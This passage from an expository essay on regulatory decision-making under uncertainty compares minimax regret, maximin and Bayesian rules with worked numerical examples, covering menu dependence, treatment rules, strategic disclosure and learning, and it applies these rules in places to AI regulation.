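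Members may also lie. If the optimist claims to be certain that the product is beneficial, the optimist's stated losses become 90 for a ban, 60 for limited release and 0 for permission. Permission then has the smallest maximum loss, the worrier's 41, so the group chooses the policy the optimist prefers. The worrier can respond by claiming to be certain of harm, which brings the group back to limited release. Savage did not think lying was a serious problem when one investigator applies the rule for a whole field and allows for every opinion that colleagues would find reasonable, but the investigator then has to decide which opinions are reasonable.

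Savage's last objection is that people may not keep the bargain. Peter is almost sure that 55% of voters supported a measure, and Paul is almost sure that 55% opposed it. They must place one joint bet, and they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the sample will mislead them. Once they see it, one of them will probably want to back out, since even strong evidence may not overturn so firm a belief. People who actually made such an agreement may feel bound by it, but Savage doubts that anyone would feel bound by one that a regulator only imagines them making.

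### The lawyers' debate about catastrophe

Legal scholars argued about decisions without probabilities well before the current debate about AI. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) opens an issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies* on the subject. Most of the argument has been about maximin payoff. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suitable when three conditions hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives could have unacceptable results. Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on those conditions and applied it to climate change and genetically modified crops. Elster made a similar case against nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date.

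Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but allows exceptions, including some cases of Knightian uncertainty. In his later article, he rejects the common objection that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. That objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities, which is the point in dispute. He worries instead that a society that paid to eliminate every hazard that could conceivably cause a catastrophe might have no money left for hazards that are merely terrible but have a 90% chance of happening.

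Tokson thinks AI is a prime case for maximin. He is answering critics who say governments should not act on risks they can't quantify. By his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting for firmer estimates.

A regret criterion can give a different answer from maximin because it also counts forgone benefits. Sunstein describes a technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A maximin regulator would ban it. Sunstein would probably allow it because he judges the possible loss "not a big deal". Minimax regret also leads to allowing it, because a ban could forgo $2 billion a year, while allowing the technology could lose only $10 million.

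He also describes a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion. Maximin again favors a ban. Under minimax regret, a ban and permission tie, each with a maximum regret of $900 billion. If the benefits could reach $2 trillion, the maximum regret from a ban rises to $2 trillion and the regulator permits the technology. If the possible costs also include human extinction, minimax regret favors a ban too, because any plausible valuation of that loss exceeds $2 trillion. The two criteria therefore agree when the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain, although *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two.

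Sunstein finds strong protective measures reasonable in the hardest cases, and if they prove excessive, "so be it". A regret-minimizing regulator would have to count the losses from excessive measures toward the regret of a strict rule. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy that Bullock (2026) co-wrote, lists possible losses, such as delayed progress on social problems and AI development moving to countries with less oversight.

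Much then depends on whether the list of states includes extinction. Gardiner would include only "realistic" threats, but Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability. Minimax regret has the same problem, because a regulator who refuses to state a prior still has to decide which states are too improbable to count. In the AI case, that decision may determine the policy.

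An analyst can use probabilities for some unknowns and not for others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) asks how to divide computing power between AI research and safety work before anyone knows how productive the safety work will be. It sets out 13 possible technologies and puts no probabilities on them, but for each one it calculates the probability of a catastrophe under every split. It then picks the split with the smallest maximum regret, measured in percentage points of that probability. This measure of regret excludes forgone benefits, which affect the choice only through a budget and a deadline that every split has to meet, so someone must decide beforehand how much delay is acceptable.

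## How much does the answer depend on which policies and states are listed?

A regulator who uses minimax regret doesn't have to defend a prior, but still has to decide which policies and states to consider. Adding a policy that nobody would choose, or a state that almost nobody believes is the true one, can change the answer.

### Adding a policy that nobody chooses

In the example of the product that may be harmful, mixed or beneficial, the minimax-regret regulator chose limited release over a ban and outright permission. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, a subsidy that pays firms to spread the product as widely as possible. The subsidy loses 200 million dollars if the product is harmful, breaks even if it is mixed and gains 200 million if it is beneficial.

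| Regret | Harmful | Mixed | Beneficial | Maximum regret | Maximum before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 90 |
| Limited release | 20 | 0 | 170 | 170 | 60 |
| Permit | 100 | 5 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Subsidize | 200 | 10 | 0 | 200 | – |

The regulator now permits the product, even though it doesn't choose the subsidy and the payoffs of the other three policies haven't changed. The best payoff in the beneficial state has risen from 90 to 200, which adds 110 to every other policy's regret in that state. Limited release already had its largest regret there, so its maximum rises by the full 110. Permission had its largest regret in the harmful state, and its maximum rises by only 10.

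A Bayesian who gives the three states probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 chooses limited release from both lists. Its expected payoff is 7, against 0 for a ban, −1 for permission and 0 for the subsidy.

Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. A regulator who could randomize would choose this subsidy with probability 3/7, but Savage shows that an option can change the best lottery even when it has no chance of being drawn. For example, if the subsidy's payoffs were −300 in the harmful state and 180 in the beneficial state, the probability of permission in the best lottery would rise from 2/7 to 13/14, and the probability of the subsidy would be zero.

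### The axiom that fails

Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available. Herman Chernoff objected to the criterion on this ground in 1954, and Manski still lists the objection among the main arguments against it. Savage compares this to telling a butcher that you will have duck instead of chicken because there are geese.

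Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He also thought the behavior natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. The committee of an optimist and a worrier from the previous section behaves the same way. Adding the subsidy to the list gives the optimist a new favorite policy, which raises the optimist's expected loss from limited release from 12.5 to 46. The expected loss from permission is 33.5 for the optimist and 41 for the worrier, so the committee switches to permission. This makes sense as a bargain between two people, but a single regulator isn't bargaining with anyone.

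John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) began the study of what a criterion must give up to avoid menu dependence, comparing criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate the results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Among criteria that use no probabilities and meet a shared list of basic axioms, only maximin payoff also satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a mild condition on mixing. Minimax regret satisfies only the weaker version of independence from the previous section, which covers new options that are never strictly the best.

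So a regulator who wants full independence without probabilities ends up with maximin payoff, which bans the product whether or not the subsidy is on the list. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compare maximin payoff (minimizing the worst cost) with minimax regret on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options, and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for maximin payoff and 0.329 for minimax regret, so the criterion that violates independence did slightly better.

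Anderson and Zachary also prove that no other way of combining regrets avoids the problem without bringing back probabilities. Suppose a third option improves in one state and becomes the best there. The regrets of the other two options in that state then rise by the same amount. A rule that avoids the problem must therefore rank the two options the same way when equal amounts are added to both their regrets in any state. The ranking can then depend only on the differences between their regrets in each state, so a continuous rule must rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights work as probabilities, which makes the rule the same as minimizing expected cost.

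Takashi Hayashi's model includes cases between the two criteria. The decision maker has a set of priors and picks the option whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest. With one prior this is the Bayesian rule, and with every possible prior it is minimax regret. Suppose the regulator gives the mixed state a probability of 0.4 and harm a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Adding the subsidy still moves the choice from limited release to permission. If the range for harm is 0.25 to 0.35, the choice stays at limited release. In a similar case in *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player thinks an opponent will make a certain move with a probability of at least 25%. Three actions are equally good for this player, but when one is removed, only one of the other two is still worth choosing.

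Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats these failures as the sign that someone perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* applies the same idea to a regulator who can assign probabilities to trial results but not to the underlying facts. Its axioms require full independence only for options whose payoffs depend on the trial results alone.

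A different approach is to look for a criterion that has every property a good one should have. Nordbrock (1974) lists eight such properties in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*. None of the common criteria has all eight. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for some kinds of problem.

### Can a fixed benchmark solve the problem?

The weaker axiom gives some protection. Shoppers choose a product more often when a slightly worse version is offered beside it, which marketers call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret can never produce this effect, because an option that is worse than an existing one in every state doesn't change the benchmark. The subsidy would have had no influence if it had yielded 80 in the beneficial state, since permission already yields 90. The options that cause trouble do very well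 in one state and badly in another.

A more ambitious defense sets the benchmark by what the regulator could do rather than by what people happen to propose. If the subsidy was lawful and affordable all along, the best attainable payoff in the beneficial state was always 200, and the original list was incomplete. Guo and Shmaya's monopoly model works this way because demand and costs determine the maximum surplus, which no proposal can raise.

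This defense is weaker when it is unclear which policies are feasible. If parliament refuses to fund the subsidy, the benchmark falls back to 90 and the regulator switches back from permission to limited release, although the vote does not change what either policy would do. And if one subsidy is feasible, a subsidy five times as large may be too. Suppose its payoffs are −1,000, 0 and 1,000. The minimax-regret choice is then the original subsidy, with a maximum regret of 800. Under the feasible benchmark, the regulator's choice therefore depends on the most extreme policy that anyone considers possible.

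Options can also expire. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that someone who plans in stages has to decide which set of options to measure regret against at each stage. If the chance to subsidize has passed, a regulator who still measures regret against subsidizing permits the product, while one who doesn't chooses limited release.

### Proposals from interested parties

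Anderson and Zachary are most concerned about public bodies that choose among projects proposed by firms. They prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. This applies to all three original policies in the product example, because each is best in one state. A competitor who wants a ban could propose a crash program for a rival product. The program would gain 80 if the first product is harmful and lose 50 otherwise.

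| Maximum regret | Original list | With the subsidy | With the rival program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 90 | 200 | 90 |
| Limited release | 60 | 170 | 100 |
| Permit | 100 | 110 | 180 |
| Added policy | – | 200 | 140 |
| *Choice* | *Limited release* | *Permit* | *Ban* |

The competitor doesn't need to want the program or expect anyone to fund it. The Bayesian with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would calculate the program's expected payoff as −11 and stay with limited release.

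The choice can also change when nobody acts strategically. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are additive. If only X and Y are proposed, the planner approves both. If Z is proposed too, the planner approves only Y, so the firm behind X loses its contract because of a proposal that is itself rejected.

Grouping decisions differently can also change the minimax-regret choice. Another of their examples has two identical projects. Approving a project has a regret of 3 in scenario A and 0 in scenario B, and rejecting it has a regret of 0 in A and 4 in B. A planner who considers each project separately approves both, because 3 is less than 4. A planner who considers them together approves only one, because the maximum regret is 4 for approving one, 6 for approving both and 8 for approving neither. So two departments with one project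 each would approve both projects, but a single department in charge of both would approve only one.

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best. This works well in the product example, where limited release wins with the original list, with the subsidy and with the rival program. But adding options can easily shift a median. Listing the subsidy twice under different names moves the choice to permission, and listing it three times moves the choice to the subsidy itself. Copies don't affect ordinary minimax regret.

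### Adding a state that almost nobody expects

Suppose the regulator goes back to the original three policies and adds a state in which the product is very beneficial. In that state, a ban yields 0, limited release 60 and permission 200. Limited release has a regret of 140 there, while the maximum regret of permission stays at 100, so a regulator who minimizes maximum regret permits the product, even if the chance of the new state is one in a billion. The Bayesian switches to permission only when the probability of the new state is above about 5.4%.

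An official who is more worried could add a very harmful state instead, in which limited release pays −100 and permission −500.

| Maximum regret | Original states | With "very beneficial" | With "very harmful" | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 90 | 200 | 90 | 200 |
| Limited release | 60 | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| Permit | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| *Choice* | *Limited release* | *Permit* | *Ban* | *Limited release* |

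The Bayesian switches to a ban only when the probability of the very harmful state is above about 6.5%.

Minimax regret, unlike the rule of equal probabilities, gives the same answer when the regulator splits a state such as "beneficial" in two. Its answer does depend on how wide a range of states the list covers.

Savage illustrates a list of states that extends too far with a paper napkin manufacturer deciding how much to spend on checking quality. The manufacturer knows neither how many napkins are defective nor how customers react to defects. Both unknowns are part of the state, and Savage says that if there is no way to observe customers, the minimax rule would put the manufacturer out of business. In practice, people use personal judgment about customers and apply formal rules only to the napkins.

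The axioms don't settle how much a catastrophe should count either. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every possible outcome in a catastrophe is worse than every possible outcome otherwise, a criterion that leaves out the catastrophe's payoffs satisfies the same axioms, and so does one that uses only those payoffs.

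### How few scenarios decide

When the regulator sets a quantity, such as a cap or a level of capacity, most scenarios on a long list may have no effect on the answer. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the regulator sets n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Their proof assumes that the best choice is unique and that in each scenario regret only grows as the policy moves further from that scenario's best choice.

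When the policy is a single quantity, raising it increases regret in some scenarios and reduces it in others. At the minimax-regret choice, the largest regret from setting it too high equals the largest regret from setting it too low, so one scenario of each kind is enough to determine the choice. In the earlier treatment example, only the extreme effects of −2 and +6 determined the share of people to treat, and adding ten values in between would not have changed that share. In figures from a British electricity capacity report, two of 19 scenarios determine the recommended 47.8 gigawatts.

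The same holds for many investment problems where cost depends on the gap between capacity and average demand. Anderson and Zachary show that a planner can delete any demand scenario that is a weighted average of others without changing the result. The result therefore depends on the outermost scenarios, which are usually the hardest to justify, and not on the carefully researched central ones.

No such limit exists when the planner approves or rejects separate projects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios. With all five scenarios, the planner approves nothing, and removing any one of them leads to a different set of approved projects each time.

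Planners often like minimax regret because its clear procedure protects them from suspicions of favoritism. But it gives the people who draw up the scenarios much of the influence that a prior would have had, and they may not know it. For example, an analyst who adds an extreme case "for completeness" may determine which policy is chosen.

### The Bayesian also needs a list

A prior must also cover some set of states, and a state with probability zero has no effect on the Bayesian's choice. If that state is actually possible, later evidence can't correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, which leaves zero at zero. Giving a real danger too little probability can be almost as bad.

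The optimistic regulator with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 wants to permit the product. If the very harmful state is on the list, this regulator should switch to limited release once that state's probability is above 3%. If the regulator assigns it 0.1% but the true probability is 10%, permitting the product has an expected payoff of −26, compared with about 3 for limited release. A minimax-regret regulator with the same list would have banned the product, for a payoff of 0.

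The Bayesian has an advantage in drawing up the list of states. Adding an unlikely state to a prior usually changes little, so a Bayesian can include many of them with small weights. A minimax-regret regulator has to include a state fully or leave it out. Leaving out states below a cut-off of, say, 1% would reintroduce probabilities. The list would also depend on how the regulator describes the states, since a 3% danger would disappear if the regulator divided it into four equally likely kinds.

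The advantage shrinks as the stakes grow. If permitting the product would lose 100 billion dollars in the very harmful state instead of 500 million, the optimist should stop permitting it once the probability of that state is above about 1 in 8,000. Nobody can tell from experience whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000, so the Bayesian's answer also depends on a guess.

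### What a regulator can do about it

A regulator can at least publish which states decide the result. One way is to remove them one at a time and choose again.

| State removed | Ban | Limited release | Permit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 100 | Limited release |
| Harmful | 90 | 60 | 5 | Permit |
| Mixed | 90 | 60 | 100 | Limited release |
| Beneficial | 10 | 20 | 100 | Ban |

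The mixed state doesn't affect the answer, so there is little reason to argue about its payoffs. The case for limited release depends on taking both harm and benefit seriously. If the probabilities of the mixed and beneficial states stay in a 4 to 3 ratio, a Bayesian would also choose limited release as long as the probability of harm is between 22% and 48%, since it has the highest expected payoff in that range.

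Anderson and Zachary suggest building the list from a few core scenarios and linking each extreme scenario to a core one that must be at least as likely. The planner then finds each option's largest expected regret under any probabilities that respect these limits, and chooses the option for which it is smallest. In the product example, suppose the regulator agrees only that the very beneficial state is at most half as likely as the beneficial one. The largest expected regret is then 86.7 for limited release, 100 for permission and 126.7 for a ban, so including the extreme state no longer leads the regulator to choose permission. The regulator must still make a judgment about probabilities, but a much easier one than specifying a full prior.

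Before anyone calculates payoffs, the regulator can limit the list to policies it has the money and legal power to carry out. That would exclude the crash program if nobody intends to fund it. The regulator can also repeat the analysis leaving out each rejected policy in turn, as it does for the states. Someone may still propose a good policy after the list has closed, and consistency is not a strong enough reason to ignore it. If the late proposal wins, the regulator can adopt it. If it loses but changes which of the other policies wins, the regulator should publish both results and explain why a policy it has rejected should affect the choice.

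## What changes when the regulator can gather evidence and revise the rule?

So far the regulator has chosen once, using only a list of states and perhaps a prior. In practice a regulator can often pay for a trial before deciding, or issue a temporary rule and revise it later.

### What a test is worth

In the example of the new product that may be harmful, mixed or beneficial, suppose the regulator could buy a test that reveals the true state. It would then choose the best policy for that state, so its only regret would be the price of the test. Without the test, the minimax-regret choice is limited release, with a maximum regret of 60 million dollars, so a regulator who minimizes maximum regret would pay up to that much for the test.

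A Bayesian would pay up to the expected regret of the best policy under the prior for the test, which is 21.5 million for the optimist on the earlier committee and 20 million for the worrier. The minimax-regret regulator would pay about three times as much because it values the test as if the product were certain to be beneficial, the state in which limited release forgoes the most.

### Rules that turn data into a decision

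Results from real trials are noisy, so the regulator also needs a plan for using them. Manski (2004), in *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, calls such a plan a *statistical treatment rule*, a function that turns the trial data and the characteristics of the people to be treated into a decision about who gets which treatment. The regulator chooses the rule before seeing the data.

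Suppose an established drug cures 50% of patients, and the regulator will test a new one on nine people. Under one rule, the regulator adopts the new drug if it cures at least five of them. Under another, which follows the usual standard in medical research, the regulator adopts it only if a drug no better than the old one would have less than a 5% chance of curing that many. That requires at least eight cures.

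Regret now depends on luck in the trial as well as on the drug. If the new drug cures 62% of patients, the trial produces fewer than five cures about 23% of the time. Under the first rule, the regulator then keeps the old drug, whose cure rate is 12 percentage points lower. Averaged over all possible trial results, the regret is 0.23 × 12, or about 2.7 points.

| Regret in percentage points | New drug cures 40% | Cures 62% | Cures 76% | Maximum over all cure rates | Average if all cure rates are equally likely |
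|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after 5 or more cures | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Adopt after 8 or more cures | 0.0 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 5.2 |
| Keep the old drug regardless | 0 | 12 | 26 | 50 | 12.5 |

The terms are confusing here. Writers on treatment rules call the figures in the first three columns "expected regret", as Opocher (2026) does in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature. "Expected" refers only to the luck of the trial. Bayesian expected regret, as the term has been used up to now, averages over the possible cure rates as well. If E_s is the average over trials when the true state is s, the two criteria are

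minimax regret: minimize the largest E_s[regret] over all states s,

Bayesian: minimize Σ p(s) E_s[regret], summed over all states s.

So a rule that minimizes "maximum expected regret" in this sense needs no prior.

No rule has a lower maximum regret than adopting after five cures, even if the regulator may choose at random. Savage's check proves this, because the rule's expected regret is highest when the new drug cures about 62% or about 38% of patients, and a Bayesian who gave those two rates even odds would use the same rule. A Bayesian who thought all cure rates equally likely would also use it. One who started with that second prior but had already seen the drug fail six patients in a row would use the eight-cure rule.

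Hypothesis tests like the eight-cure rule are nonetheless standard in drug approval. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify the error rates researchers accept, which are a 5% chance of adopting a drug that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing a better one. Tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake. Manski (2019) reports in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that, across a wide range of sample sizes and trial designs, choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial came much closer to optimal than common tests did.

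Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, finds that minimax regret usually comes close to this simple rule, except with very small samples and some trial designs. But minimax regret can waste data when the regulator records many characteristics of the patients. Without assumptions about how the effects in different groups are related, minimax regret uses each group's results only for that group. If the regulator divides patients finely enough by age, most groups have nobody in the trial, and minimax regret ignores the data. A Bayesian's prior would normally imply that 41-year-olds respond much as 40-year-olds do. A minimax-regret regulator has to add that assumption by excluding the states where they respond very differently.

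The low maximum regret is also a property of the rule, and Opocher stresses that a policymaker can't use it to judge the recommendation that the actual sample produces. If the new drug cures 62% of patients but too few of the nine sampled recover for the rule to recommend it, the regret is the full 12 points.

### When the data cannot settle the effect

A bigger trial reduces the role of luck, but it cannot recover missing outcomes, such as those of patients who drop out. Manski gives another example of missing outcomes, from the sentencing of young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of that group committed no new offense within two years. Of the 89% they did not confine, 41% committed none. The records cannot show what either group would have done under the other sentence.

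If the state confined everyone, the share who stayed out of trouble could be anywhere from 2.5% to 91.5%. If it confined no one, the share could be from 36.5% to 47.5%. Confining everyone could therefore be up to 45 percentage points worse than confining no one, and confining no one could be up to 55 points worse than confining everyone. Minimax regret selects confining everyone because its largest possible shortfall is smaller. Someone who assumed that judges had sentenced at random would compare the 23% of confined offenders who stayed out of trouble with the 41% of unconfined offenders who did, and would confine no one.

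The rule favors confining everyone, despite confinement's worse record, because judges confined so few offenders, only 11%, that the state can't rule out a very good result. A Bayesian would have to estimate how the other 89% would have behaved in confinement. Assuming the 11% would have done as well outside as the others did, confining everyone is better only if more than about 43% of the 89% would have stayed out of trouble in confinement. That is nearly twice the rate among those the judges did confine, although judges may have picked the offenders most likely to offend again.

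Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study data that are both noisy and incomplete. Their main example is a government that has trial results only from other countries. Suppose a trial in the most similar country estimates a program's gain per person with a standard error of $4, and the gain at home could differ from the gain there by up to $20.

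The maximin regulator again ignores the trial and keeps the status quo. One minimax-regret rule gives the program to nobody if the estimate is below −$20, to everybody if it is above +$20, and to a share of people that rises steadily in between. At an estimate of +$10, 75% of people get the program. This rule's maximum regret is $10 per person, compared with about $13.50 for a rule that adopts the program fully whenever the estimate is positive.

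Other rules have the same worst-case regret of $10. One of them gives the program to 74% of people at +$10, but to only 90% at +$20, and never quite to everybody. Any blend of the two rules also works, so infinitely many rules satisfy the criterion. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the first rule because it splits the population least often. If the gains could differ by less than about $5 (1.25 standard errors), there would be only one minimax-regret rule, and it would adopt the program fully or not at all, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the foreign estimates. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye 2007) finds that with three or more treatments, the rule may give everyone the same one even when the data leave the effect uncertain.

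A regulator can normally discard a rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. When the data settle which policy is better, this test often eliminates every rule except those that adopt the program when results exceed some cut-off. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data do not settle this, the test eliminates nothing, not even a rule that adopts the program only after bad results. The regulator's choice of criterion or prior then matters much more.

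### When someone else chooses the evidence

Companies and researchers who want a particular decision often control what the regulator sees. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) analyzes a researcher who must report truthfully but may leave things out. In an example adapted from the paper, a study covers 1,000 patients of two types.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (500 patients) | 0 of 400 recover | 0 of 100 recover |
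| Type 2 (500 patients) | 50 of 100 recover | 100 of 400 recover |

The treatment halves the recovery rate among type 2 patients and does nothing for type 1. A policymaker who saw the whole table would not adopt it, because 25% of all patients would recover without it and 12.5% with it. Now suppose the researcher hides how many of the untreated type 2 patients recovered. The overall recovery rate without treatment could then be anything from 0 to 50%. A maximin policymaker compares the worst cases, 12.5% with treatment and 0 without, and adopts the harmful treatment.

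This trick does not work under minimax regret. Treating everyone could forgo up to 37.5 percentage points, while treating no one could forgo at most 12.5, so the policymaker still treats no one.

Rosenthal proves that in problems of this kind a researcher can get a maximin policymaker to choose any treatment by hiding a single dimension of the data. The corresponding result for minimax regret holds only if the policymaker cannot randomize or split the population. Even then, the researcher in the proof hides all the data, which gives every treatment the same maximum regret, and the policymaker has to break the tie in the researcher's favor. A policymaker who sees no data has good reason to be suspicious. If splitting is allowed, there are cases in which no disclosure can make the treatment the researcher prefers the minimax-regret choice.

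Disclosure rules limit the problem whichever criterion the regulator uses. Since 2007, US law has required researchers to register many clinical trials, including the outcomes they will measure, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.

### Sticking to a plan

A Bayesian who plans ahead has no reason to change the plan when the evidence arrives. The expected payoff of a plan is

Σ P(result) × expected payoff of the planned action, given that result,

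summed over all the results that might occur. The action planned for one result affects only that result's term, so the best plan has the best action after every result that can occur. When the result comes in, Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities that the regulator used in planning.

A plan that minimizes maximum regret at the start can stop doing so partway through, even if no new information arrives. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a student with an exam in two days. The student can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be easy or hard. With numbers that fit the paper's conditions, the payoffs and regrets are as follows.

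| | Easy exam | Hard exam | Maximum regret on day one | Maximum regret on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 11 | 8 | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

On day one the student plans to play and then study. By day two it is too late to study on both days, so the best attainable payoff for a hard exam drops from 11 to 4. Studying on day two has a maximum regret of 4, compared with 2 for playing, so the student plays again and ends up following the plan that looked worst at the start. If studying stands for safety testing and a hard exam for a harmful product, the example describes a regulator who keeps putting off the tests.

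One way to prevent the reversal is to keep options that are no longer available in the benchmark. The day-two regrets are then 7 for studying and 9 for playing, so the student studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that this method always prevents such reversals when no information arrives between stages. However, it requires the regulator to care about those unavailable options, which many decision theorists consider irrational.

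The other fix is to consider only plans one will actually carry out. A student who foresees playing on day two would drop "play, then study" from the list. Of the two plans left, studying on both days has the smaller maximum regret, 8 compared with 9.

A further problem arises if the regulator in the nine-patient example waits for the trial to finish and then applies minimax regret afresh. If some patients recover and others don't, the result completely rules out only cure rates of 0% and 100%, so the new drug might still cure nearly everyone or nearly no one. Adopting it and rejecting it both have a maximum regret of about 50 points, so the data have no effect. Halpern and Leung describe the same problem with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. If the decision maker updates each candidate probability separately, the range is still 25% to 75% after 100 tosses.

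*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* proposes weighting each candidate distribution in proportion to how probable it made the evidence. The decision maker multiplies expected regrets by these weights before taking the largest. In the paper's example, a robot is delivering 1,000 cupcakes, of which either one or ten are broken. Delivering gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Turning back gains nothing, and checking first lowers the payoff by 4,999. At the start, checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If the robot then learns that the first 100 cupcakes are good, the weight on "ten broken" falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret from delivering is then about 3,900, compared with 4,999 from checking, so the robot delivers without checking.

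Applying the same method after the nine-patient trial also leads to adopting the new drug whenever at least five patients recover, as the rule chosen in advance does. The two do not always agree. Halpern and Leung show that preventing reversals once information arrives requires both keeping lost options in the benchmark and having a set of weighted probabilities that meets a demanding condition. A single prior always meets this condition.

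Bayesian consistency also has a limit: it applies to plans that specify an action for each possible result, not to schedules fixed in advance. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, find that the best fixed path for an interest rate generally differs from the path that a policymaker who keeps learning expects to follow. Suppose a charge of x reduces pollution by x or by 3x, with equal odds, and the regulator wants to minimize the expected squared difference between the reduction and 1. Before it learns the effect, its best charge is 0.4. Afterward, it will charge either 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.67. So a published schedule of future charges can be optimal as a commitment and still poorly predict what the regulator would charge if it were free to revise.

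### Learning while a firm develops the technology

Much of the evidence about a new technology comes from using it, so the current rule affects what the regulator will know later. Suppose the decision about the new product covers two years. The regulator can spend the first year testing the product without releasing it, or it can release the product to some or all users and observe what happens. Either way, it knows the true state by the second year. The table gives total payoffs over both years, in millions of dollars, for the two Bayesians.

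| First year | Optimist's expected payoff | Worrier's expected payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 48 | 20 | 90 |
| Limited release | 62 | 16 | 60 |
| Full release, if reversible | 74.5 | −21 | 100 |
| Full release, if irreversible | 53 | −82 | 200 |

The worrier tests first. The optimist releases the product to everyone if the regulator can withdraw it later, and starts with a limited release otherwise. Minimax regret selects limited release in both cases.

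Economists who use a prior to model AI regulation disagree for similar reasons. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) consider a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and they find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Joshua Gans (2025) points out that adopting sooner reveals harms sooner if regulators learn about them mainly from use, and that the case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2025) conclude that mandatory testing before release is not enough by itself, but comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap and developers are also liable for the harm they cause.

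In all three models, everybody learns the same things, and the regulator knows how the learning works. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops both assumptions. In its model, a firm raises the level of a technology step by step and can't go back. Higher levels are good for society if the technology is safe and bad if it is dangerous. The firm and the regulator share a prior, but the firm is more willing to take risks and learns more along the way. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns. It can tax or subsidize each step, and it wants the highest payoff it can guarantee however the firm learns.

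The worst case for the regulator is a firm that learns a little. Suppose both sides start 60% sure that the technology is safe. The firm takes the first step at 60% and needs two more percentage points of confidence for each further step, up to 70% for the sixth. The regulator accepts one step at 60% but wants 80% confidence for any more. A firm that learned nothing would stop after one step, as the regulator wishes.

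If each step has an 8 or 9% chance of exposing a harmful technology, each step that passes without bad news raises the firm's confidence by about two points, just enough for it to take the next one. The firm goes on through all six steps unless it gets bad news, and 64% of harmful technologies get through. A firm that learned much faster would do less damage. If the first step exposed five in six harmful technologies, a firm with no bad news would be 90% confident, and the regulator would agree that it should go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the dangerous pattern "weak optimism". They think it is likely wherever harm takes the form of rare disasters, because every month without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. They present this result as a reply to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who argues that releasing AI gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make it safe.

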